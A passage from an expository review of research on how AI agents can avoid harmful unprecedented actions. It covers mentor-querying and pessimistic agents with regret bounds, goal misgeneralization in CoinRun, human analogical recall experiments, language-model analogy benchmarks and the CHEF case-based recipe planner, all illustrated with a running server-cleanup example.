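As T grows, the added risk and the share of decisions that need a question both shrink to zero. How fast they do so depends heavily on n. For a million decisions, the 2025 formulas give:

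| Dimensions | Threshold ε | Share of decisions with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 93% |

The bound on added risk has the same values as the last column. With ten dimensions, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the added risk is below 53 percent, and the omitted constants and logarithms could raise that figure above 100 percent. These are worst-case limits, and an actual agent might do far better, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. The authors describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

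### How many cases it takes

Dimension matters because it affects how many cases are needed to cover the space of possible situations. Suppose L is 2, so the error can grow by up to 2 per unit of distance. To keep the error within 0.1, a past case must lie within 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05 of the new situation.

If situations differ in one feature that runs from 0 to 1, and each case covers a stretch of 0.1, ten well-placed cases cover every situation. Two features require 10 × 10 = 100 cases, and n features require 10^n. These counts use the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two situations as their largest difference on any one feature. Under the ordinary straight-line distance that Plaut and colleagues use, each case covers less, so more cases are needed.

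If the server agent describes directories by five features, it needs 100,000 cases. Its forty deletions cover at most 0.04 percent of the space. Halving the tolerable error to 0.05 would multiply the number of cases by 2^5, to 3.2 million. Because the agent looks only at cases with the proposed action, it may also need a separate set of cases for each action.

An agent may need far fewer cases if it meets only a small part of the space. Most cache directories probably resemble each other, so a few dozen cases might cover nearly all of them. But the unusual directories, where the agent most needs a case, would remain uncovered.

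### Where the guarantee stops

The proofs measure distance between situations and assume a fixed, finite set of actions. The default learner can't propose an action outside the set, such as deduplication on a server where the agent can only delete, archive or compress, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Somebody could add the action to the set, and the agent would then ask before first using it. But an agent that writes its own commands has practically unlimited actions, and the bound on questions grows with the number of actions. Treating all commands that delete something as one action keeps the set small, but then the description of the situation has to capture every important difference between those commands.

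The agent must also be able to find out how far the present situation is from the nearest stored one, using a suitable measure of distance. It doesn't have to know L or build the measure itself. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

The algorithm helps when there is no similar case, but with a poor distance measure it can still retrieve the wrong one. If distance depends only on name, size and age, rates-cache might lie 0.01 from a directory that the engineer deleted, although deleting rates-cache is almost certain to do damage. Local generalization can then hold only if L is about 100. At that value, with a tolerable error of 0.1, a case would have to lie within 0.001, and covering even one feature would take 500 cases. If L stays at 2, the assumption is false, and the agent deletes the tax tables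 without asking.

Outcomes that change abruptly cause the same problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a more nuanced encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The assumption would then hold again, but whoever designs the encoding has to know about the jump, just as a chemist has to know which small changes to a molecule make it toxic.

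Finally, the agent is only as safe as its mentor. An engineer who doesn't know about the billing service's tax tables might delete rates-cache. An agent that copied her would have zero regret, but billing would still stop.

### When there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each situation, the agent either abstains and gets a reward of 0, or acts and gets a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Acting is beneficial in the most familiar situation, and the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

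They proved that no method works if every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose L is 2 and the agent faces 1,000 decisions, all at a distance of 1,000. In a good world acting always earns 1, and in a bad world it earns 1 − 2 × 1,000 = −1,999. Both worlds satisfy the assumption and look the same until the agent acts. If they are equally likely, the expected regret is at least 999.5 for an agent that acts even once and 500 for one that never acts. Both figures grow with the number of decisions. The Heaven or Hell problem therefore remains even when similar situations have similar outcomes.

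If the situations instead come at random from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm succeeds in the long run. It abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar situation. Inside the region, it divides situations into small cells and keeps acting in each cell until the results show that acting there is harmful. It therefore learns from errors that are harmful but tolerable, which Plaut and colleagues' agent can't do. It also assumes that abstaining is harmless, but on the server, leaving a full disk alone could bring down billing.

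### Pessimism about anything unprecedented

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses a large collection of world models instead of a measure of distance. Each model predicts the observations and rewards that will follow any action, and the agent weights the models by how well they have predicted so far. It takes the most probable models until they make up some share β of the total weight, such as 95 percent, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It asks a mentor if every plan has a worst case of zero, and is also likely to ask if it expects the mentor to do much better than its own plan.

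Suppose the agent has never deleted rates-cache. Besides the true model of the server, its collection contains a twin that makes the same predictions until the agent deletes rates-cache, then predicts zero reward forever. Until that deletion, every observation counts equally for or against both models. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always considers the twin, and the worst case for deleting rates-cache is zero reward. So the agent does something else or asks, even if it doesn't know about the tax tables and nobody has listed this deletion as dangerous.

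Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance that the agent is the first to cause a given unprecedented event is at most (1 − β) ÷ (c × w), where w is the true model's initial weight and c is the twin's weight relative to it. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1 percent requires a β of at least 0.9999999. They also show that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor and that its rate of asking falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes, and the calculations are intractable except with very simple models.

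In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar result with a simpler agent. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it initially assigns some probability to rewards as low as −B, where B is a large number. After a long run of high rewards, trying something new could raise its reward only slightly but, by its own estimate, might lower it to −B. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value from acting falls to −1 or below.

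In this theory, a moment is novel if a short program could read the agent's history and stop at exactly that point. "Stop the first time the agent deletes rates-cache" is a short program. A program that stops at the 4,317th deletion of a browser cache has to include that number, which makes the program longer and the moment less novel. Actions become familiar through repetition, with no need to compare their features.

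If an event takes K bits to describe, the agent will never be the first to cause it as long as B is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant. Each additional bit doubles the B required. The agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on at most about T^(2/3) of its first T steps, or 10,000 in a million, regardless of the number of dimensions. But this estimate omits constants, some of which grow with the square of B, so protecting against more complicated events quickly raises the actual limit. The agent is also an idealization that no computer could run exactly.

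This approach covers novel actions such as deduplication, because switching deduplication on for the first time is an unprecedented event with a short description. But the agent doesn't predict what deduplication will do, so it would be just as reluctant to try a harmless new command. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't achieve anything new that is beyond its mentors' abilities.

### Asking where the hypotheses disagree

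Kosoy's agent can tell harmless novelty from dangerous novelty, provided it starts with the right hypotheses. It has a finite list of them, each describing both how the world works and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent drops hypotheses that become too improbable. At intervals, it picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

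In the server example, one hypothesis might be that nothing depends on rates-cache, and another might be that billing depends on it. The forty deletions fit both. Kosoy's agent leaves the decision to the engineer, because under the second hypothesis she would never delete the directory. If she does delete it, the agent can rule that hypothesis out.

In Kosoy's bounds, the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4) and the regret as H^(3/4), where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead. For a million steps that would be about 32 delegations, not counting factors that increase steeply with the number of hypotheses. Kosoy shows that the agent approaches the best possible performance, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor.

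The weakness is that the list of hypotheses may be incomplete. If no hypothesis includes billing's dependence on rates-cache, the deletion may look safe under every hypothesis, and the agent will then go ahead without asking. Kosoy's proof also requires a finite number of states, but a real server is never in exactly the same state twice.

### Asking too late

The methods that rely on a mentor work only if the agent asks for help before it makes the mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and kept running right. They then let the agent ask for help from a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places.

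Five of their methods had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. All five did better than getting no help. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and it rarely asked when it came across the coin in an unusual place. Two other methods used an anomaly detector, applied either to the screen or to the agent's internal representation of it. These did better than the first five, but only about as well as asking at random moments.

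The researchers trained two controllers in the test levels to find out what was possible, though a real agent couldn't train there in advance. One controller received the screen image and requested help on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation. It requested help on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal representation probably didn't include the coin. Running right had always been enough in training, so the agent didn't need to learn to recognize the coin.

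In that representation, the distance between a level with the coin at the end and one with the coin in the middle would be close to zero. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would then treat the level with the moved coin as familiar, much as it would treat rates-cache if its distance measure ignored dependence.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found that deciding when to ask for help is also difficult beyond CoinRun. The study compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including other video games and robot tasks. The agents had mastered their training tasks without needing an expert, then faced changed tasks where they could ask one for help but were penalized for doing so. No method was consistently the best, and all of them performed substantially worse than a controller trained on the changed tasks.

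## Experiments on finding the right analogy: people and language models

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm looks up the nearest stored situation, so it needs a measure of distance that picks out the right case. People face a similar problem when they draw on experience. Psychologists have found that the similarities that bring a past case to mind differ from those that make it a good basis for a prediction.

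### What makes an analogy sound

Suppose the server agent's memory also holds a report from the company's office. Somebody cancelled an old phone line that never seemed to carry any calls, and the elevator's emergency alarm stopped working. The alarm depended on the phone line and had no substitute for it. The billing service depends on rates-cache in the same way, although a phone line otherwise has little in common with a directory of tax tables.

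According to structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner introduced in 1983, these shared relations make the comparison a sound analogy. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in how things are related, whether or not the things themselves are alike. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) gives two rules for a consistent mapping. Each item in one situation can correspond to only one item in the other, and if two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too. For example, if "the alarm depends on the line" matches "billing depends on rates-cache", the alarm must match billing and the line must match rates-cache.

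First-order relations connect objects, as in "the alarm depends on the line," while higher-order relations connect whole statements, as in "cancelling the line caused the alarm to fail," which links two events. According to the theory, people prefer to match systems of facts connected by higher-order relations. The connections have to run in the same direction in both situations. If A causes B and B causes C, and we match A, B and C to x, y and z, then a story in which x causes y and y causes z is analogous, but one in which x causes y and z causes x is not.

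A reasoner can then add to the new case whatever appears only in the old one. If the agent has noticed that billing reads the files in rates-cache, the phone-line case suggests that removing them will make billing fail. Forbus and colleagues describe such inferences as conjectures, which the reasoner has to test by other means.

A consistent mapping doesn't determine the prediction either. Forbus and colleagues describe an experiment by Spellman and Holyoak, who asked people to compare the Gulf War with the Second World War on the assumption that Saddam Hussein corresponded to Hitler. Some people matched President Bush with Churchill and the United States with wartime Britain. Others matched Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with the wartime United States. Both mappings are consistent, but they could support different forecasts.

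The forty harmless caches, by contrast, have only surface similarity to rates-cache.

### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether people can use a sound analogy from a distant field. They gave students a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so they do damage only where they meet.

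Before seeing the problem, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Any large force would set off mines on the roads, so he divides his army into small groups that converge on the fortress along different roads. In one experiment, the researchers told students that the story might help and let them look back at it. Of those who read it, 76 percent proposed at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8 percent of students who read no story. Another group read about a general who uses the same maneuver for a different problem, sending soldiers down many roads so that the whole country can see his parade. In this group, 49 percent proposed converging rays.

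Students did much worse when they had to think of using the story themselves. In a later experiment, students memorized three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what they thought was a test of recall. They then tried the radiation problem. Of the 12 students who received a hint to use the stories, 11 found the full solution. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 found any of it, and Gick and Holyoak suspected that just one of those had used the fortress story. Both groups remembered that story about equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

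A follow-up with 37 students used only the fortress story and gave the hint at the end. Sixteen students found the solution without the hint (two before they had read the story), 12 more found it with the hint, and 9 never did. The hint separates two of the three points of failure. The 12 had failed to retrieve the story, while the 9 failed to draw the right inference from it even after being told to use it.

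In Pedone's (2001) summary of these experiments and their follow-ups, about 10 percent of people typically succeed with no story and 30 percent with a story but no hint. About another 50 percent succeed after a hint.

### Karla the hawk

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, used a much larger set of stories to find out which kinds of similarity help people recall a case. In one story, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses. She offers him some of her own feathers, and he is so grateful that he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

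Students read 32 stories, 20 of which mattered for the experiment. A week later, they read 20 new stories and wrote down any of the earlier stories that came to mind. Each new story matched one earlier story in one of four ways. Other students rated each pair from 1 to 5 for similarity and for soundness, meaning how well someone could predict the second story from the first.

| Type of match | New story | Shared with Karla's story | Recall | Soundness | Similarity |
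|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who promises not to attack eagles | Objects, events, causal structure | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Surface similarity | An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who later shoots her with a bolt that carries them | Objects, events | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Analogy | A country offers computers to a neighbor that attacked it, and the neighbor promises peace | Events, causal structure | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
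| First-order match | A country sells computers to a neighbor, which later uses them to guide missiles against it | Events | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Shared objects raised recall from around 10 percent to more than 50 percent. Shared causal structure made no significant difference to recall, although the soundness ratings depended on it almost entirely. Across the 80 pairs of stories, the correlation between soundness and recall was 0.008. Overall similarity doesn't explain recall either. People rated the analogies as more similar to the originals than the surface matches were, but recalled them less than a quarter as often.

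In an earlier experiment, 30 MIT students recalled more of the analogies, 44 percent, but they recalled 78 percent of the surface matches. The same students then rated the soundness of the matches, giving surface matches an average of 2.80 and analogies 4.40, so they had mostly recalled stories they considered poor grounds for inference.

Gentner and colleagues tested two other explanations. One was that surface matches had worked because familiar objects and events together suggested a familiar causal pattern. To test this, they wrote stories that shared almost nothing with the originals except objects. Students recalled the original for 17 percent of these stories, compared with 7 percent of analogies.

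The other possibility was that students had never learned the causal structure of the original stories. To test this, the researchers had new groups read the stories and, a week later, choose which of two new stories best matched each original. When both options contained objects similar to those in the original, students chose the one with the right causal structure 82 percent of the time, so they must have stored that structure. When neither did, they chose correctly 55 percent of the time, close to chance, because they couldn't retrieve the structure from a story about different things.

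In the surface match, the eagle dies from a side effect of her own gift. Someone who remembered Karla and knew only that the eagle had given feathers to the sportsman would predict that she was safe. The story of the country that armed its attacker would be a better precedent because it has the same plot as the eagle's, but it contains no birds, hunters or feathers. Gentner and colleagues didn't test whether one of these two stories reminds people of the other, but their results suggest that it rarely would.

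Other experiments found a smaller advantage for surface similarity. Gentner and colleagues cite work by Holyoak and Koh, who gave people different earlier versions of the radiation problem. Surface and structural similarity had about equal influence on whether people used the earlier version spontaneously, but only structural similarity affected whether they could apply it.

### A two-stage model of recall

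Because structural matching takes so much computation, Forbus and colleagues built a model of recall, MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), that makes a cheap comparison first:

1. For every stored case, the model keeps a list of how often each term occurs in its description. Terms include objects, their properties and relations.
2. It multiplies each count for the new situation by the matching count for a stored case and adds up the products. The case with the highest total, and any others within 10 percent of it, go on to the second stage.
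3. A program called the structure-mapping engine compares the structure of each remaining case with that of the new situation. It pairs up matching terms, combines the pairs that are consistent with each other, and gives extra credit for deeply connected relations.
4. The model returns the best match or matches, along with the inferences they suggest.

For example, suppose the agent describes the proposed deletion with six terms, each used once: directory, cache, large, unchanged, remove and depends-on. An old cache deletion shares the first five, so it scores 5. The phone-line case shares only "remove" and "depends-on", so it scores 2. A case needs at least 4.5 to reach the second stage, so the structure-mapping engine never examines the phone-line case.

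The first stage misses distant but apt cases because they share relations with the new situation but few objects, while everyday cases share many objects. It also ignores how the terms fit together. The list records that one thing depends on another, but not which depends on which, so a case with exactly the right structure gains no advantage from it.

To test the model, Gentner and colleagues coded nine sets of their stories by hand. They put the four variants of each story into the model's memory and used the nine originals as the new situations. The model retrieved seven literally similar stories, four surface matches, one analogy and no first-order matches, the same order as in people. Only three of the nine analogies passed the first stage, and the second stage, which scores overall similarity and not structure alone, rejected two of them. These results support the two-stage explanation,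 though a match in rank order on nine sets of stories is fairly weak evidence about how human memory works.

The version that Gentner and colleagues tested always returned at least one case, however poor the match. An agent with such a memory would find a precedent even for switching on deduplication. The researchers were experimenting with thresholds that would let the model recall nothing.

### Everyday recall, experts and training

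Critics of these experiments argue that recalling stories from a laboratory booklet differs from recalling one's own experience. In a study Gentner describes, Blanchette and Dunbar found that people produced many more analogies when arguing persuasively than when performing a memory task. But people who need an analogy for an argument can make one up without recalling anything.

Trench and Minervino avoided this problem by using popular films that people had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They asked participants to argue persuasively about a scenario analogous to one in a film. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent of participants used the film in their argument, compared with 30 percent when it didn't. Surface similarity still mattered, but 30 percent is well above the 7 and 12 percent that Gentner and colleagues found for analogies in two of their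 experiments.

Gentner adds that in ordinary life, things that look alike often work alike too. Searching by surface similarity is therefore reasonable for routine work, but not for cases where appearance is a poor guide to how things work.

People may also use analogies without noticing. In Day and Goldstone's *Analogical Transfer From a Simulated Physical System* (2011), students controlled a simulated ball that swung between two elastic bands, using a fan that blew to the right. Some had to make the ball reach the far right, which required running the fan only while the ball was moving right. Others had to stop it in the middle by running the fan only while the ball was moving left.

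The students then used advertising to control the population of a city, which appeared on the screen as rows of numbers. The same equations governed this task and the earlier one with the ball. Students did better when their goal for the city matched their goal for the ball, whether or not they reported noticing the analogy. Experiments that count only the cases people report may underestimate how much people use past experience. But people who don't notice which experience is guiding them can't check whether it applies.

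Training can make structural recall more likely. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) describe comparing analogous examples during learning as the best-established way to promote it. They report that Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that recall improved when people had to compare two earlier stories, but not when they simply read both. Comparison draws attention to what the examples have in common, which the learner can store as a general pattern. Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that stating the general principle alongside two stories also helped. FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one replication of that study, from 2023, which succeeded.

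Novick, cited by Gentner and colleagues, found that expert mathematics students were more likely than novices to recall a problem with the same structure. When experts recalled one that was only superficially similar, they rejected it sooner. In the MAC/FAC model, experts may do better because they describe everything in their field with the same relational terms, which then enter the lists that the first stage compares.

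An engineer could try the same thing with the agent's memory by having the agent record whether each resource has no substitute, is used only briefly, belongs to another team, or is slow to restore. If all four terms apply to both the phone line and rates-cache but to none of the old caches, the phone-line case's score rises from 2 to 6 while the old caches' scores stay at 5. Only the phone-line case would then reach the second stage. But as with any similarity measure, she has to know in advance which terms will matter.

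### Language models on letter strings

Much of the research on analogy in language models has used letter-string problems. In a simple one, "abc" becomes "abd", and the task is to change "ijk" in the same way. The natural answer is "ijl", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, describe an early dispute over letter-string analogies. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 equalled or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings. In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell reordered the alphabet to test whether such results depended on its familiar order. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate, while people did about as well as before. In 2025, Webb and colleagues replied that models did better on altered alphabets when they could run code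 for operations such as counting. They took this as evidence that the models could reason by analogy in unfamiliar settings.

Long and colleagues then tested five newer models on 1,200 problems each, using a scrambled alphabet. If the alphabet began m, q, a, t, z, for instance, the rule that turns "abc" into "abd" would turn "mqa" into "mqt". The relevant letters were next to each other in the new alphabet in half the problems and two places apart in the other half.

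| Model | Letters adjacent | Letters two apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In the earlier study by Webb and colleagues, people scored 51.5 percent on the harder version. GPT-5.4 applied these rules almost perfectly in a scrambled alphabet, though every problem used the same scrambled order. The other models struggled with specific kinds of problems. On the harder version, Kimi-K3 solved only 48 percent of those that required repairing a faulty sequence, and Qwen3.8-27B solved 3 percent.

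### Far analogies

Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) tested analogies between real things and abstract patterns in *ARCANA*. Each of their 200 puzzles shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The changes are based on things like melting ice, burning candles and rings that slide down a column, but the solver isn't told the source.

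In one puzzle, light blue-green cells represent ice, red cells hot water and blue cells cold water. Ice melts if it touches hot water, leaving as many cold-water cells as there were ice and hot-water cells before. In another puzzle, ice melts only where sunlight reaches it. A solver who thinks of melting ice has found the right kind of case but still has to work out from the examples what causes the melting.

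Eighty undergraduates each tried some of the puzzles once, and 58 percent of their answers were exactly right. GPT 5.2 solved 48 percent of the puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro 29 percent, Grok 4.1 Fast 19 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 7 percent. The models had up to 12 attempts at each puzzle, so the gap would be wider if they had only one. All four models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

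Finding a valid analogy seemed to help. Among people, naming one correlated moderately (0.39) with giving the right answer. On the pulley puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro always identified a valid analogy and got 67 percent of the answers right, while GPT 5.2 never identified one and got none right. But some solvers reached the right answer without a valid analogy. For example, a puzzle based on Kepler's second law can be solved by noticing that the size of a purple area never changes. A high score on ARCANA is therefore only indirect evidence that a model can recall distant cases.

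### What models encode and what they answer

A model might also represent an analogy internally without using it in its answers. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, looked for such cases in Meta's Llama 3 models. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify matching passages using a model's internal activity. They then compared the probe's rankings with the rankings the model gave when asked directly. Their main score, mean average precision, is 1 if every true match ranks above every false one.

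One task used lines from Augustine's Latin sermons that echo each other in form and meaning. The probe scored 0.93, while the models' own answers scored 0.17 to 0.18. This gap may come largely from the position of the lines, rather than from knowledge of analogies that the models fail to use. Matching lines usually stand close together in a sermon, and ranking the lines by distance alone scored 0.98. The models didn't have this clue when asked directly, because the researchers listed the candidates in random order.

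The other task was to match stories that illustrate the same proverb. The probe and the models' answers both scored about 0.35, so there was no sign of hidden knowledge. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 only by asking, and both scored about 0.82. But Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score of the four models on ARCANA, so a model's result on one kind of analogy is a poor guide to its ability on another.

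### Recalling a case and predicting what an action will do

In the letter-string problems, the model sees the example it has to follow. McGovern and colleagues supplied a list of candidates. On ARCANA, the model has to think of the source itself, but it is given the examples and knows that it is solving a puzzle. None of these tests reproduces Gick and Holyoak's condition without a hint, in which people had met the useful story earlier and had no reason to think of it again. In agents that follow retrieved memories, a separate search program often retrieves them, so the model's skill with analogies helps only if that program finds the right case.

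The experiments on people don't measure the prediction of side effects either. The radiation problem states the danger to healthy tissue at the outset, so students had to avoid a known side effect. The soundness ratings in the hawk experiments measured how far people thought they could predict one story from another, but nobody had to predict an unknown outcome.

In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students were asked to solve the general's problem themselves before attempting the radiation problem. Some proposed sending small groups down a single road, one after another. Of those 24 students, 10 later suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That plan fails because the healthy tissue still receives as much radiation as the tumor. The students seem to have reused the plan without predicting the damage to healthy tissue, but some may have known that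 it wouldn't work and included it anyway, because the researchers had told them to write down every idea.

Recalling a similar case can also keep people from thinking of other solutions. In the experiment with the fortress and parade stories, students who read no story proposed an average of 2.12 solutions besides converging rays, while those who read about the fortress proposed 1.17. Protecting the healthy tissue directly, for example by shielding it, occurred to 28 percent of the students who read no story and 2 percent of those who read about the fortress. An agent that settles on a precedent early might likewise overlook safer ways to free the disk.

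In the hawk experiments, every new story had a match among the stories the students had already read, so the results can't show how well people recognize that they have no precedent.

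## Case-based programs that anticipate the effects of actions

People tend to recall past cases that look like the present one, even when another case would give a better prediction. Programmers can avoid this by choosing which features a program uses to file its cases. *Case-based Planning* (Hammond, 1986) describes CHEF, a program that creates Szechwan recipes by changing old ones. When a dish goes wrong, CHEF identifies the cause and files the failure under the features that produced it. If a later request has the same features, CHEF predicts the problem before it chooses a recipe.

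### From soggy broccoli to crisp snow peas

CHEF began with ten recipes. In one run, a user asks for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, and the program takes these steps:

1. It retrieves a recipe for beef with green beans, which matches the request except for the vegetable.
2. It replaces the beans with broccoli and adds a step for chopping it.
3. It runs the recipe in a simulator, which applies rules about how each cooking step affects each ingredient. The beef gives off 4.8 teaspoons of liquid, and the broccoli, which spends three minutes in the same pan, turns soggy.
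4. It traces the failure back through the simulator's record. The liquid made the broccoli soggy, stir-frying the beef produced the liquid, and the liquid served no purpose in the recipe.
5. It looks up remedies for this general type of problem, in which a side effect of one process spoils the conditions that another needs at the same time. Only one of the three remedies on file fits, which is to separate the two. The new recipe cooks the broccoli first, takes it out of the pan, cooks the beef, then returns the broccoli for half a minute.
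6. It stores the new recipe with a label for the problem it avoids, and links its memory of the failure to the features that predict it.

In the last step, CHEF generalizes the features as far as its rules allow. Any meat gives off liquid when stir-fried, so "beef" becomes "meat". The rule about sogginess applies only to crisp vegetables, so "broccoli" becomes "crisp vegetable". From then on, CHEF predicts soggy vegetables whenever a request combines stir-frying, meat and a crisp vegetable.

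A request for chicken and snow peas has all three features. CHEF adds "avoid soggy vegetables" to its list of goals, which leads it to the new beef and broccoli recipe. It swaps the ingredients, and the snow peas stay crisp. According to Hammond, without the prediction CHEF would have started from its recipe for chicken with peanuts, which shares more obvious features with the request, and the snow peas would have gone soggy.

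CHEF learned from other failures in the same way:

| Dish that failed | Cause | Repair | Later dish for which CHEF predicted the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry soufflé (fell) | Liquid from the fruit | More egg white | Kirsch soufflé |
| Duck dumplings (greasy) | Fat in the duck | Remove the fat | Duck pasta |
| Stir-fried fish (tasted of iodine) | The fish itself | Marinate it in rice wine | Stir-fried shrimp |
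| Hot beef (dry) | Salt added during cooking | Add the salt afterwards | Hot chicken |

The prediction about kirsch was the furthest from the original case. CHEF had traced the fallen soufflé to an intermediate cause, too much liquid for the amount of egg, and had linked the failure to liquid ingredients as well as fruit. A warning about fruit alone would not have applied to kirsch, which is a liqueur.

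### Where the causal knowledge comes in

CHEF uses its causal rules to simulate a dish, explain what went wrong and determine how widely the lesson applies. Without the explanation, it would have only a record that one recipe had failed. The beef and broccoli dish also contained garlic, sugar, soy sauce and rice wine, and that record would not rule them out as causes.

Hammond contrasts this with programs that look for features common to many examples. One, Michael Lebowitz's IPP, learned from stories about IRA attacks that such attacks always kill two people, because two people had died in every story. An agent that learned from the billing outage in this way might start avoiding 60-gigabyte directories. It would need more outages to learn that size was irrelevant, whereas CHEF can learn from a single failure.

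CHEF's explanations are more reliable than an agent's would be in practice. Its simulator stands in for the real world, and CHEF explains each failure with the same rules that produced it, so, as Hammond points out, it can explain every failure it encounters. An agent on a real server may not know that billing reads its tax tables from rates-cache. It could then blame the outage on a network fault and file the failure under the wrong features.

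CHEF's rules also implied, before the program had cooked anything, that the broccoli would go soggy. CHEF could have prevented even the first failure by checking the recipe in the simulator, but Hammond deliberately excluded this by treating a run of the simulator as the actual cooking. He criticized Robert Wilensky's planner PANDORA for relying on simulation. To fetch a newspaper in the rain, PANDORA simulated going outside, found that it would get wet, and added a raincoat to the plan. The next time, it would have to discover the problem again. Hammond's *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures* (1986) calls the alternative "anticipate and avoid". In this approach, the planner goes straight from the rain to a plan that deals with it.

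That saves effort from the second occasion onwards, but Hammond is clear that a case-based planner can foresee only the kinds of interaction it has already encountered. This limitation is acceptable in a recipe program, because the first failure ruins one plate of broccoli. For an agent that might delete the only copy of the tax tables, simulating the action first is worth the extra work if the agent has a simulator that includes the billing service.

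The features that predict a failure must also be visible before the program acts. Every request to CHEF lists the main ingredients, and the program stores which ones are crisp or liquid. After the outage, a similar agent on the server could file the failure under "a program reads these files" and "there is no other copy". It would then also anticipate a failure from deleting a directory of fonts that the invoice printer needs, even if nobody had called the directory a cache. But before each deletion, the agent would have to check whether any program reads the files.

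### New failures from old repairs

Hammond reports that CHEF created 21 recipes, and he summarizes 20 of them. For ten of the 20, the program predicted a problem it had met before, and nine of those ran into no new trouble. The tenth failed at the first attempt, as did seven of the ten recipes without a prediction. The other three raised no problems. These figures don't measure how accurate CHEF would be in general, because Hammond chose most requests to cause a failure or to test what the program had learned from one.

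Three of the eight failures are especially relevant to side effects, because CHEF had a similar case and went wrong in adapting it:

- For stir-fried shrimp, CHEF correctly predicted the taste of iodine and retrieved the fish recipe, which avoids it with a marinade. It then added a step for shelling the shrimp, but put it after the marinade, when the shrimp were too slippery to shell.
- For a chocolate soufflé, CHEF adapted the strawberry recipe and kept the extra egg white. Without the liquid from the fruit, the soufflé came out dry.
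- For fish with peanuts, CHEF added salt to bring out the taste of the nuts, which brought back the taste of iodine. It added more rice wine to mask the iodine, but the extra liquid ruined the texture of the fish. It finally replaced some of the wine with crushed ginger.

The marinade and the extra egg white each worked as repairs because of conditions in the original dish, but CHEF reused them without checking whether those conditions still held. An agent on the server could make the same mistake if it learned to copy every directory to another disk before deleting it. That repair would protect the tax tables, but it could fill the second disk and stop the programs that use it.

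### Learning what actions do by watching

Hammond wrote CHEF's causal rules by hand, but the Companion, a general architecture for programs that reason and learn by analogy, can build models of actions from recorded episodes. *Analogy and Episodic Memory to Support Domain Learning in a Cognitive Architecture* (Forbus, 2017) describes how it used replays of six games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build cities, explore and fight. For each action by a human player, the program recorded the state of the game before and after. It then used general rules of thumb to work out which immediate events the action explained.

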